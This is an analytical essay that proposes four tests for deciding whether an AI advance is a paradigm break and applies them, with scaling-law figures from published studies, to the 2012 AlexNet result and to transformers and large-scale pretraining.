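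That requirement is hard to meet. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time). They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs well, and they accept that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM exponent. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. In the made-up case, the gain at 10 million units is about 25, but it would be 13 if the new exponent were 0.095 and 46 if it were 0.105. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their measured gap between exponents by a quarter in each direction, holding the error at 10^16 operations fixed, their estimate of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute ranged from 485 to 35,860.

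If a new method lowers the floor itself, then beyond some point the old method can never match the new one, and the formula no longer applies. That would be a larger change than a new exponent. An advance worth a constant factor of 1,000 would fail the test, because a constant factor only shifts the curve, however large it is.

The test has no result yet for reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably do grow with scale, partly because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. But it knows of no work that measures the gain as a function of compute, and a clean experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after so many other stages of training.

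### The signal test

A company wants a model that identifies birds in photographs. It has 100,000 photographs labelled with the species and 10 million unlabelled ones. The old method trains the model by comparing its guesses with the labels, so it can't use the unlabelled photographs, and the model gets 60% of new photographs right. A new method also trains the model to fill in a hidden part of each photograph, which requires no labels.

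The company can vary the number of unlabelled photographs and keep everything else the same. Suppose the new method scores 61% with none of them, 68% with a million and 75% with all 10 million. The model is learning from information that the old method could not use, so the advance passes the test. If the method instead scores 75% with none, the company has found a better algorithm for the data it already used, and the advance fails.

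Selecting better training data also fails the test. The company might find that the clearest 50,000 labelled photographs train a better model than all 100,000, but the old method could already learn from every one of them. Buying another million labelled photographs fails too, because they contain new information, but of a kind the old method could always have used.

Selection can still be powerful. Gundlach and colleagues cite a result by Sorscher and colleagues that, with the right rule for discarding examples, error can fall exponentially as data grows. That would be faster than any power law, so such an advance could change the scaling relation completely and still fail the signal test. The gains from ordinary differences between datasets seem much smaller. In another study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute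 efficiency, although the study claimed a factor of 10 for its own filtered dataset. Some of these gains may also shrink as training runs grow. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small scales but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

The boundary is less clear than the bird example suggests. If people rate thousands of web pages for quality and a filter learns from their ratings, the selection contains new information. A fair check would compare that filter with one that has no access to the ratings. The signal test would also miss some large advances. Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers and LSTMs to predict the same collection of web text, so any advantage the transformer had did not come from a new signal.

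### The scarcity test

Suppose a developer spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on exercises written by experts. Another $1 million would add 0.5 points to the model's score if spent on compute and 0.2 points if spent on exercises, so compute is the scarce input. After a change in training method, another $1 million would add 0.3 points if spent on compute and 0.9 points if spent on exercises, so exercises are now the scarce input.

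A sensible developer would start shifting money to exercises, which would gradually erase the evidence. Each further batch of exercises helps less, until the last million dollars brings the same improvement whichever input it is spent on. By then, only the budget shows that anything happened, and it might now stand at $50 million for each input. The test therefore needs either a measurement of returns soon after the advance or a record of spending over several years.

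A price change can produce the same pattern without any advance. If the price of chips tripled, $1 million would buy a third as much compute and add only about 0.17 points, less than the 0.2 from exercises. An analyst can check for this by redoing the comparison at the old prices. In this case, compute comes out ahead again and the apparent break disappears. Budget shares alone are no better as evidence, since spending on an input can rise because its price has risen or because companies are copying their rivals.

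The test can also miss a new method that increases the value of the input that was already scarce. For example, raising the exponent from 0.08 to 0.10 makes each extra unit of compute more useful in large training runs, so a developer who was already short of compute would want it even more.

### Older tests from the economics of technology

Economists and management researchers have tried to make the same distinction in other industries. Dosi, in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), applied Kuhn's idea of scientific paradigms to technology. On his account, continuous change follows a trajectory set by a paradigm, and discontinuities come with a new paradigm. Movement along a scaling law and most curve shifts would count as progress along an existing trajectory.

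In Dosi's account, a paradigm also defines what counts as progress, so researchers who judge a new method by the measure they developed for the old one may record no improvement. For example, text prediction error may not show the gains from reasoning training.

*Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) quotes a stricter criterion from Tushman and Anderson (1986). In a technological discontinuity, "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". This is close to the last part of the axis test, but it makes no allowance for cost. Taken literally, it would exclude any advance that an older method could match with enough compute, however expensive.

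Tushman and Anderson also divided discontinuities by their effect on skills. Competence-enhancing discontinuities build on what existing firms know how to do, while competence-destroying ones require new skills and knowledge. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), their later paper on the cement, glass and minicomputer industries, found that a breakthrough tends to begin an "era of ferment", in which rival versions compete until one becomes the dominant design, followed by incremental progress. The length of the ferment and the type of firm that sets the standard depend on how the breakthrough affects existing skills.

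They found that the original breakthrough never became the dominant design, so the first version of a new method may be a poor guide to the version that lasts. They also found that most of the technical progress in the three industries came during eras of ferment, so returns measured in such a period may overstate later ones. An advance that passes the four tests early should therefore be tested again once its design has settled.

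The effect on skills is a poor test on its own. A company that moves to a new kind of chip may have to retrain all its engineers while its models improve no faster than before. How established firms fare is an equally unreliable test. Rothaermel and Hill studied discontinuities that made established firms' technical skills obsolete, in four industries over 26 years. They argue that these firms decline as a group when anyone can buy what is needed to bring the new technology to market, as happened to makers of electromechanical calculators. When established firms own specialised assets that newcomers lack, they can gain instead, as drug companies did by forming alliances with biotechnology firms. The results broadly supported this argument. OpenAI's release of both GPT-4o and o1 is therefore weak evidence for or against a paradigm break.

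Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, found "great confusion" in this literature about what changes discontinuously. Most researchers who studied discontinuities as changes in competence didn't report how they measured the degree of technical change. The four tests avoid part of that problem because each concerns a measurable quantity, though companies keep many of the necessary figures private.

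### Overlapping tests and the choice of reference

The tests overlap, so passing three is not three times as convincing as passing one. In the bird example, the new method passes the signal test by learning from unlabelled photographs. The company can collect these by the million, so they may become a new scaling axis, and labels may no longer be the scarce input that limits progress. One discovery would then account for all three passes. A new axis in particular usually changes what is scarce, because it gives developers something else worth buying.

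The exponent test is more independent, but a strong result on the axis test can make it impossible to apply. If no amount of the old input would match the new method, there is no finite gain to plot against compute. Results that differ across the tests are often more informative. If an advance changes only the exponent, it makes compute more productive and a forecaster can fit a new curve to the same inputs, whereas an advance that opens a new axis requires adding an input to the forecast.

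All four verdicts also depend on what the advance is compared with. If a developer uses the better of the two methods with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, quadruples its compute every year, and makes no further algorithmic improvements, its compute-equivalent gain over the older method grows by about 41% a year. Its gain over the method it already uses doesn't grow.

Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real designs. They compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each piece of text, with two baselines. Measured against LSTMs, the series appears to make algorithmic progress of about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, the rate is zero, because they assume that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought doubts that assumption and cites two studies in which the gain grows with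 compute. One puts it at a factor of 7 for 10^22 operations, and the other at a factor of 20 for 10^20. If those studies are right, the rate against ordinary transformers would be above zero but would still differ from the rate against LSTMs.

A claim that something is a paradigm break is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the old method, the inputs, the measure of performance and the range of compute. The document library in the earlier example would be a break to a forecaster who predicts scores from training compute alone, because scores would rise with no change in training compute. Another forecaster might already have included the size of the library but assumed too small a return, in which case only the exponent would be wrong.

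## Was the deep learning revival of 2012 a break?

Deep learning took over computer vision after a neural network, later known as AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network. AlexNet is the most common example of a paradigm break in AI, and enough time has passed to see its effects.

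### The contest and the older method

Entrants trained their software on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of new photographs for which the software's five best guesses did not include the correct label. AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Some later tables list AlexNet at 16.4%, which hardly changes the comparison.

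AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five were convolutional, each sliding small filters across the image and recording where a pattern appeared. The first layer had 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and later layers combined their outputs into larger patterns. The last three layers turned the result into a score for each category. Training used backpropagation, which calculates how a change in each parameter would affect the error. It took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many calculations at once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the training total at 4.7 × 10^17 operations.

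The older method relied on features that researchers designed by hand. One popular kind, SIFT, summarises the directions of the edges around selected points in an image. Further steps condensed these summaries into a list of numbers. A simple classifier then assigned a category to each list, and it was the only part that learned from the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, describes the older systems as "multi-stage hand-tuned pipelines". On the data from the 2010 contest, the best published pipeline had an error of 25.7%, and Krizhevsky and colleagues got 17.0%.

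Many vision researchers had thought hand design was unavoidable. According to the prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators. The stated reason was that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

The size of AlexNet's jump depends on the scale used to measure error. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it at three years of progress at the earlier pace for the raw error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal.

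### Did compute begin to pay?

Compute was already an input before 2012, so it passes the axis test only if adding more of it brought little return under the older method and steady gains under the new one.

Researchers began to use much more compute to train AI systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of notable systems published since 1952. Until 2010 it doubled every 21.3 months, roughly the pace at which chips improved. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months. Ten years at the first rate gives a 50-fold increase, and ten years at the second gives an increase of about 2 million times. The early rate is based on only 19 systems, but that small sample can't explain such a large difference. The data show faster growth from 2010 but no sudden jump in compute around that year.

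Heavy spending alone doesn't prove high returns. Erdil and Besiroglu provide more direct evidence. They fitted this formula to published ImageNet results from neural networks:

accuracy = σ(0.889 + 0.159 t + 0.154 ln C) × σ(1.783 + 0.019 t + 0.063 ln D)

Accuracy here is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. C is training compute and D is the number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's. t is years since 2012. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

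Setting t to 0 and D to 1 holds the algorithms and the images at their 2012 level. The formula then gives an accuracy of 61% with AlexNet's compute, 71% with a hundred times as much and 78% with ten thousand times as much. The axis test requires this kind of steady gain. But the coefficient on compute is uncertain. Across its 95% interval, with the other coefficients fixed, the accuracy with a hundred times the compute ranges from 66% to 75%. The calculation also depends on networks that people built later, because nobody trained one that large in 2012.

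Deep networks were also making gains beyond photographs, including in speech recognition. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language.

The test also requires that the older method could not have caught up with feasible resources, and the evidence for this is weaker. The lowest error rate in the 2010 contest was 28.2%, and two more years of work on hand-designed features had reduced it by only about two percentage points by 2012. These results show what further research effort achieved, but there are no comparable results for a feature pipeline run with a hundred times the compute.

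Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, believed that AlexNet had greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, but they didn't try to calculate by how much. Instead, they made an informed guess about a different problem, the game of Go. They thought that simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing system, until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute.

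### Did the returns exponent change?

The prologue to the reprint of the AlexNet paper asserts that hand-engineered methods "do not scale as well" as general learning procedures. This is a claim about scaling exponents, but the prologue gives no measured curve for either method.

The 2010 comparison can't show how either method's error changed with the amount of data, because both used the same 1.2 million images. The pipeline's error was about 1.5 times the network's. Ignoring any error floor, if the ratio would also have been 1.5 with 12,000 images, the two methods had the same exponent with respect to data, and the network was better by a constant factor. If they would instead have tied at 12,000 images, the network's exponent was higher by about 0.09.

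Erdil and Besiroglu's formula doesn't help either. It covers only neural networks, and its time term has the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant factor each year. It therefore represents every algorithmic improvement in the use of compute as a shift of the curve and cannot show a change in the exponent.

They do describe one suggestive experiment, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a network that LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The techniques cut its error by more than half without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, a much newer design, performed poorly when he gave it the same compute as the 1989 network. Some newer designs evidently need scale before they perform well, as they would if their exponents were higher. Both designs are neural networks, though, so the experiment provides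 no evidence about hand-designed features.

### Was there a new training signal?

People supplied the labels both before and after 2012. In the older pipelines the labels affected only the final classifier, whereas in AlexNet backpropagation used them to adjust every layer, including the filters applied to the pixels. The network could therefore learn which patterns were useful, a decision researchers had previously made.

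This was a major change in how the software learned, but it fails the signal test. On the 2010 data, the network and the pipelines had the same photographs and labels, so the improvement came from using existing information better.

Dhar would probably disagree, since his summary of AI's paradigms lists "sensory" data as a source of knowledge that deep learning added. His argument is strongest for cases like the medical scans he discusses, which people had to describe by hand. But in the ImageNet contest, the older software already calculated its features from the pixels using methods people had designed, so nobody had to describe each photograph.

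Krizhevsky and colleagues also made their training set 2,048 times larger by cropping and mirroring the photographs. The copies contained no new information about the world, and a feature pipeline could have used them too.

### Did the scarce input change?

Deep learning eased the feature-design bottleneck that Dhar described. Once a network could learn features itself, another month of a specialist's design work was worth much less.

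Compute was a limit from the start. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate were the main limits on their network's size. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

Labels were also scarce. Choosing one category out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels provide about 12 million bits. The network had 60 million parameters and tended to overfit, which means memorising its training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. One remedy was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step so that they can't depend too closely on one another. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, so the researchers were in effect using more compute, which was itself scarce, to make up for the shortage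 of labels.

The investment in ImageNet's labels came before AlexNet and helped to make it possible, so it can't count as a response to the network's success. *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) compares ImageNet, which has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, to the earlier PASCAL VOC collection, which has 20,000 images in 20 categories. ImageNet is about 700 times as large, and its creators conceived it in 2006 and released it in 2009.

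Compute is better evidence, as long as the change wasn't merely a fall in price. GPUs had made arithmetic cheaper, which would encourage anyone to buy more, but the older methods could use GPUs too. Sevilla and colleagues cite work from 2008 that used GPUs to train support vector machines, a standard type of shallow classifier. Price also can't explain the whole increase. Training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year after 2010, compared with about 1.5-fold a year when it was keeping pace with hardware. Most of the difference presumably came from larger budgets and longer training runs. Nobody seems to have measured what another dollar would have bought in 2011 or 2013 if spent on features, labels or chips.

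### The case for continuity

Almost nothing in AlexNet was new in principle. Several research groups had trained multilayer networks with backpropagation in the 1980s, and LeCun's digit-reading network dates from the end of that decade. Sevilla and colleagues list more recent precedents:

- Researchers described the use of GPUs for machine learning in 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006.
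- A network from 2009 had 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet.
- Dan Cireşan and colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers by 2010. They later won a traffic sign recognition contest, also before AlexNet.
- In speech recognition, deep learning became the dominant view between 2009 and early 2012.

For these reasons they date the deep learning era from 2010, though their estimates barely change if it starts in 2012.

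AlexNet's own refinements look like ordinary algorithmic progress. Its simplified artificial neurons let it train several times faster than standard ones would have. A second GPU, which allowed a larger network, cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Normalising the neurons' outputs cut it by another 1.2, and changing how layers summarise neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. These three reductions add up to 2.7 points, out of the 8.7 that separated the network from the best pipeline on the 2010 data.

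None of the four tests depends on the age of the components. Backpropagation existed for decades before there was enough labelled data and compute for deep networks to do well on difficult photographs, and the tests concern how performance changed after that. The precedents do matter for dating the change, because they suggest that it took place over several years in several fields, and that AlexNet made it obvious to people outside those fields.

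### Progress after AlexNet

The winning error rate in the contest continued to fall quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives top-5 error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person gets about 5% of the images wrong. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell over time. They retrained well-known networks, mostly from public code, and stopped training each one when it matched the accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a halving about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. They attributed the gain to several innovations, including sparser connections between neurons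 and shortcuts that let information skip layers.

The exact figure depends on details of the method. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Changing how quickly the newer networks' learning rates decayed often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

A fixed accuracy target can also hide progress. VGG-11, a 2014 network, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that AlexNet could reach, so on this measure it was a step backwards, but its final accuracy was higher.

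Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a shorter halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. Over seven years, that interval implies a gain of between about 10-fold and 2 million-fold, so the estimate is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's. Part of the difference comes from the choice of accuracy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every three weeks.

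In their formula, the second factor is 0.86 for AlexNet's images and the algorithms of 2012, so even unlimited compute could not have raised accuracy above 86%. An 88% target was out of reach until algorithms used data better, which makes the later fall in the compute needed to reach it look enormous.

They also divided the improvement in accuracy since AlexNet among its causes. For ResNet-50, a network from 2015, better algorithms accounted for 65% and compute for 35%. For a much larger and more recent vision transformer, algorithms accounted for 42%, compute for 44% and additional data for 15%. Algorithms mattered most in the early years, and later gains depended more on compute and data, which had limited AlexNet.

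None of these figures includes the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown could measure savings only from AlexNet onward, because no earlier system had reached the target. The 44-fold gain describes ordinary progress after the change, and they warn that it may greatly understate algorithmic progress in the period as a whole.

### Verdict on each test

The verdicts below compare deep networks with pipelines of hand-designed features, on image recognition, from about 2010.

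| Test | Verdict | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New scaling axis | Pass | Nobody measured how far the older pipelines could improve with much more compute |
| Different returns exponent | Undecided | There are no matched curves for the two methods |
| New training signal | Fail | Dhar's broader definition would count raw sensory data as a new source |
| Changed scarce input | Probable pass | There is no direct measurement of returns per dollar, and the investment in labels came first |

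These results support calling deep learning a paradigm break in computer vision, mainly because it gave people a reason to buy more compute than was useful with the older method. A forecaster extrapolating from the 2010 and 2011 contests would have needed to add compute as an input.

The verdict on AlexNet alone is different. There is no evidence that it passed any of the four tests when compared with the GPU-trained convolutional networks that Cireşan's group had already built. It was a larger training run with several good curve shifts. It used the same kind of labels and the same scarce chips as those networks, and more compute was already improving results.

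## Was large-scale pretraining a break, or was the Transformer?

Between 2017 and 2022, language modelling went through three changes that people often describe as one, although they pass different tests for a paradigm break. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. In 2018 developers began pretraining transformers on large amounts of unlabelled text, and OpenAI did this at a much larger scale with GPT-3 in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models the same year, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022.

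### A network, a way of training and a measurement

The transformer is a network design that relies on attention, a calculation that lets each piece of text draw directly on other pieces. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, carries a running summary forward as it processes text. During training, a transformer can process every position in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The first transformer was trained to translate using pairs of matching sentences in two languages, the same kind of data that competing systems used.

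Pretraining is a training method that doesn't require a transformer. In early 2018, researchers pretrained LSTMs on plain text and reused them for tasks such as answering questions. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT did the same with transformers later that year. GPT learned to predict the next word, and BERT learned to fill in words hidden from a passage. Developers then trained each model a little further on labelled examples of a specific task. GPT-3 often made this further training unnecessary, because a user could put a few examples in the prompt instead.

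OpenAI tested the contributions of the transformer and pretraining to the first GPT separately. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score on a set of language tasks by about 6 points, while skipping pretraining lowered it by about 15. Pretraining therefore mattered more at that size, but a comparison at one size can't show how either gain changes with compute.

The scaling laws were measurements that developers could use to predict what a larger training run would achieve, which made it easier to justify paying for one. Their main effect on the models themselves was to guide how developers divided compute between a larger network and more text.

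### Evidence that the exponent stays the same

Early evidence suggested that no network design changes the returns exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasingly large portions of several datasets, searched for the best model at each size, and fitted a power law to the resulting errors.

For word prediction, Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure, using 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection. The exponents were within about 1% of each other, at 0.066. Two very different speech recognition networks also shared an exponent, of about 0.30. In character prediction, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut the error by about 5% but changed the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. They concluded that better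 designs shift the curve without making it steeper, and they had found nothing that did.

These exponents measure returns to data, whereas the exponent test concerns returns to compute. Suppose the best model size grows as the amount of data raised to a power p, and compute is proportional to model size times data. Compute then grows as data to the power 1 + p, so

compute exponent = data exponent / (1 + p)

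In the character experiments, p was 0.78 with the older optimiser and 0.92 with the newer one. The compute exponents were about 0.053 and 0.050, so the newer optimiser had slightly better returns to data but slightly worse returns to compute. Equal data exponents therefore don't guarantee equal compute exponents, although a difference this small would hardly amount to a break. A more serious limitation is that the study didn't include a transformer. All its language networks were recurrent, meaning they read text one step at a time.

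Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did include transformers in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which estimated that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted formulas relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. In their preferred formula, algorithmic progress multiplies the value of both model size and training data by a constant factor each year. Under this formula, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

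They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time. When this was the only form of progress allowed, the formula predicted models left out of the fit about as badly as formulas with no algorithmic progress. When they allowed both changing exponents and a yearly multiplier, the multiplier explained almost all of the progress. They judged progress through changing exponents to be negligible.

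This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because exponents that drift gradually over a decade poorly describe a single switch to a new network. Another formula from Ho and colleagues gives transformers and other networks separate exponents, which is closer to the exponent test. Its prediction error was only about 3% higher than that of their preferred formula, so the data could barely distinguish the two. As they acknowledge, researchers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger models at the same time. A change in exponent could therefore look like steady yearly progress.

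Their estimate for the transformer itself doesn't settle the question either. They assumed that switching to a transformer lowers the removable error by the same percentage at every size, and their best fit was a 4.6% reduction. This is equivalent to a compute gain of 6.6 times at 10^22 operations and 7.2 times at 10^25. The gain hardly grows, largely because of that assumption.

### Training LSTMs and transformers side by side

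Gundlach and colleagues tested the question directly by training LSTMs and transformers on the same web text. Their models were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One series used LSTMs of the kind in use before 2017, another an early transformer, and a third a modern transformer with four later improvements. They tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each series. They then subtracted an error floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute.

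| Network | Returns exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

To reach a removable error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. On the fitted curves, the transformer reaches these targets with roughly 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 operations, so the efficiency gain rose almost fourfold while the transformer's compute rose about thirtyfold. Individual training runs gave 5.9 instead of the fitted curves' 7.9, but the gain grows in either case.

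The later improvements did much less. Measured one at a time, better placement of normalisation (a step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range) gave a 1.87-fold gain, a new way of encoding word positions 1.44, and a new activation function 1.17. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a combined gain of about 3.6 over the early transformer, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33. Removing one component from a system designed around it can exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original.

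They treat the later improvements as a curve shift, although their two transformer exponents differ slightly. If that difference is real, the gain from these improvements would almost double between 10^16 and 10^22 operations, which is still far less than the growth in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

### From 29-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget and nearly five orders of magnitude beyond their largest training runs. At that scale they estimate a total gain of 3,360 over an LSTM:

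- The switch from LSTMs to transformers, with compute divided as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, contributes a factor of 352.
- Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to that division contributes 3.7.
- Everything else, including mixture-of-experts, contributes 2.6.

Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, the total gain that the calculation can explain, and the correction brings the share to 88%. Both changes are scale-dependent. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, missing innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap.

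The total is much less certain than the shares. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter and held the rest of the formula fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This check is harsh because it also moves the curve away from the errors they measured, but even in their gentler version the total varied more than seventyfold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, partly because the calculation holds the other gains constant at every size.

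The estimate also conflicts with Ho and colleagues' figure of 6.6 at almost the same scale, whose 95% interval reaches only 28. Ho and colleagues included many non-transformer designs besides the LSTM, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Gundlach and colleagues find some agreement at 2017 levels of compute, where they estimate 77 and credit Ho and colleagues with 60. But Ho and colleagues were citing that figure from Hernandez and Brown, who had measured it on a single translation benchmark. A review by Josephson and his team put the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale.

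The comparison depends heavily on how well the LSTMs were tuned. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer, after finding that two layers did worse at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. They also dropped a standard precaution against overfitting because it made the results worse. Most of the other settings came from a 2017 study. One of them let training updates trace errors back only 32 tokens, while the transformers trained on passages of 128 tokens. This may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage.

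The transformer exponent is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in an independent study, but that study supports only the transformer curve. The best support for the LSTM curve is a study of speech sounds by Droppo and Elibol, which also found a steeper curve for transformers. Better tuning would have to raise the LSTM's exponent by almost 40% to remove the difference. It is therefore fairly likely that transformers have the higher exponent, but the factor of 352 is little more than a rough illustration of the possible effect.

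### Why the Chinchilla correction is different

The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla scaling after their model, fails the exponent test because it leaves a well-run transformer's exponent unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues explain why its gain still depends on scale with Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The second term is the error due to a limited model, and the third is the error due to limited text. With 10^23 operations to spend, the two rules for choosing N and D give very different models:

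| | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 222 billion | 15 billion |
| Tokens of text | 75 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Error from limited model size | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Error from limited text | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Total removable error | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Kaplan's rule makes the network so large that too little compute is left for text, which explains the sevenfold gain from Chinchilla scaling at this size. But at 10^19 operations, the two rules give 267 million and 228 million parameters, and the errors are almost identical. Below 10^19 operations, Kaplan's rule gives too small a model.

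Under Chinchilla scaling, the model-size and text error terms both shrink as compute to the power −0.154, so their sum is a power law with a single exponent. Under Kaplan's rule, the model-size term shrinks as compute to the power −0.25 and the text term as compute to the power −0.076. The text term shrinks more slowly, so it eventually dominates the sum and the curve flattens.

Later researchers traced the original mistake to several small errors. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, left some parameters out of their count, and fixed a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small runs.

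### Progress depends on the reference

Even if the transformer did change the exponent, algorithms didn't necessarily keep improving afterwards. With exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a developer could train the same modern transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, roughly the growth rate for notable models, and its compute-efficiency advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 70% a year without any change to the algorithm.

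The same effect explains why Gundlach and colleagues find a rate of 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary transformers. A transformer that follows Kaplan's rule could be a third reference. Around 10^23 operations, the gain over it grows roughly with the square root of its compute, faster than the gain over an LSTM.

Published rates of progress can include the growing benefit of the one-time switch from LSTMs to transformers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that this benefit partly explains the eight-month halving time. Forethought illustrates how much compute matters with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. The gain was 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 operations. The corresponding halving times are about 7 and 13 months, and even the slower rate comes mostly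 from the switch to transformers.

The LSTM is the right reference for deciding whether the transformer was a break in 2017, because the transformer replaced it, but a forecast of next year's algorithmic gains should use the best current model instead. A forecaster who adds a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs to the expected growth in compute would count some of the benefit of that growth twice.

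### Did unlabelled text provide a new signal?

The transformer fails the signal test, since an LSTM can learn from the same text. Predicting the next word wasn't new in 2018. Hestness and colleagues had already trained LSTMs to do it on hundreds of millions of words, without labels. The new step was using this training to improve models at other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Previously, developers had trained a separate model for each task, mainly on labelled examples.

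Pretraining passes the test when compared with that older practice. The first GPT scored about 15 points lower when OpenAI trained it only on the labelled examples, so the unlabelled text must have provided useful information. This comparison is close to the experiment the test requires, although a complete version would vary the amount of unlabelled text in several steps.

The new source was also far larger. Hestness and colleagues used a translation dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs, or about 130 million tokens in each language. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as that dataset had in either language. Nobody could have labelled that much text by hand for each task.

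### New signal or better selection after 2019?

It is less clear whether later improvements in training data brought a new signal. An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effects of data and model design. The researchers took one public recipe for training transformers and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. With 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe. The two gains were mostly independent, and the sum of a fixed effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

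The experiment suggests that, at least for small models, data contributed more than design to the routine progress after the transformer. It doesn't show that data mattered more than the transformer itself, because every recipe tested was already a transformer.

Most of that gain seems to come from better selection. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from much larger web scrapes, filtered by a classifier that predicted which pages would improve a model. The older method could have learned from any of those pages, so the gain fails the signal test. However, upvotes are human judgements about quality, so a filter based on them brings in information that the pages themselves may not contain.

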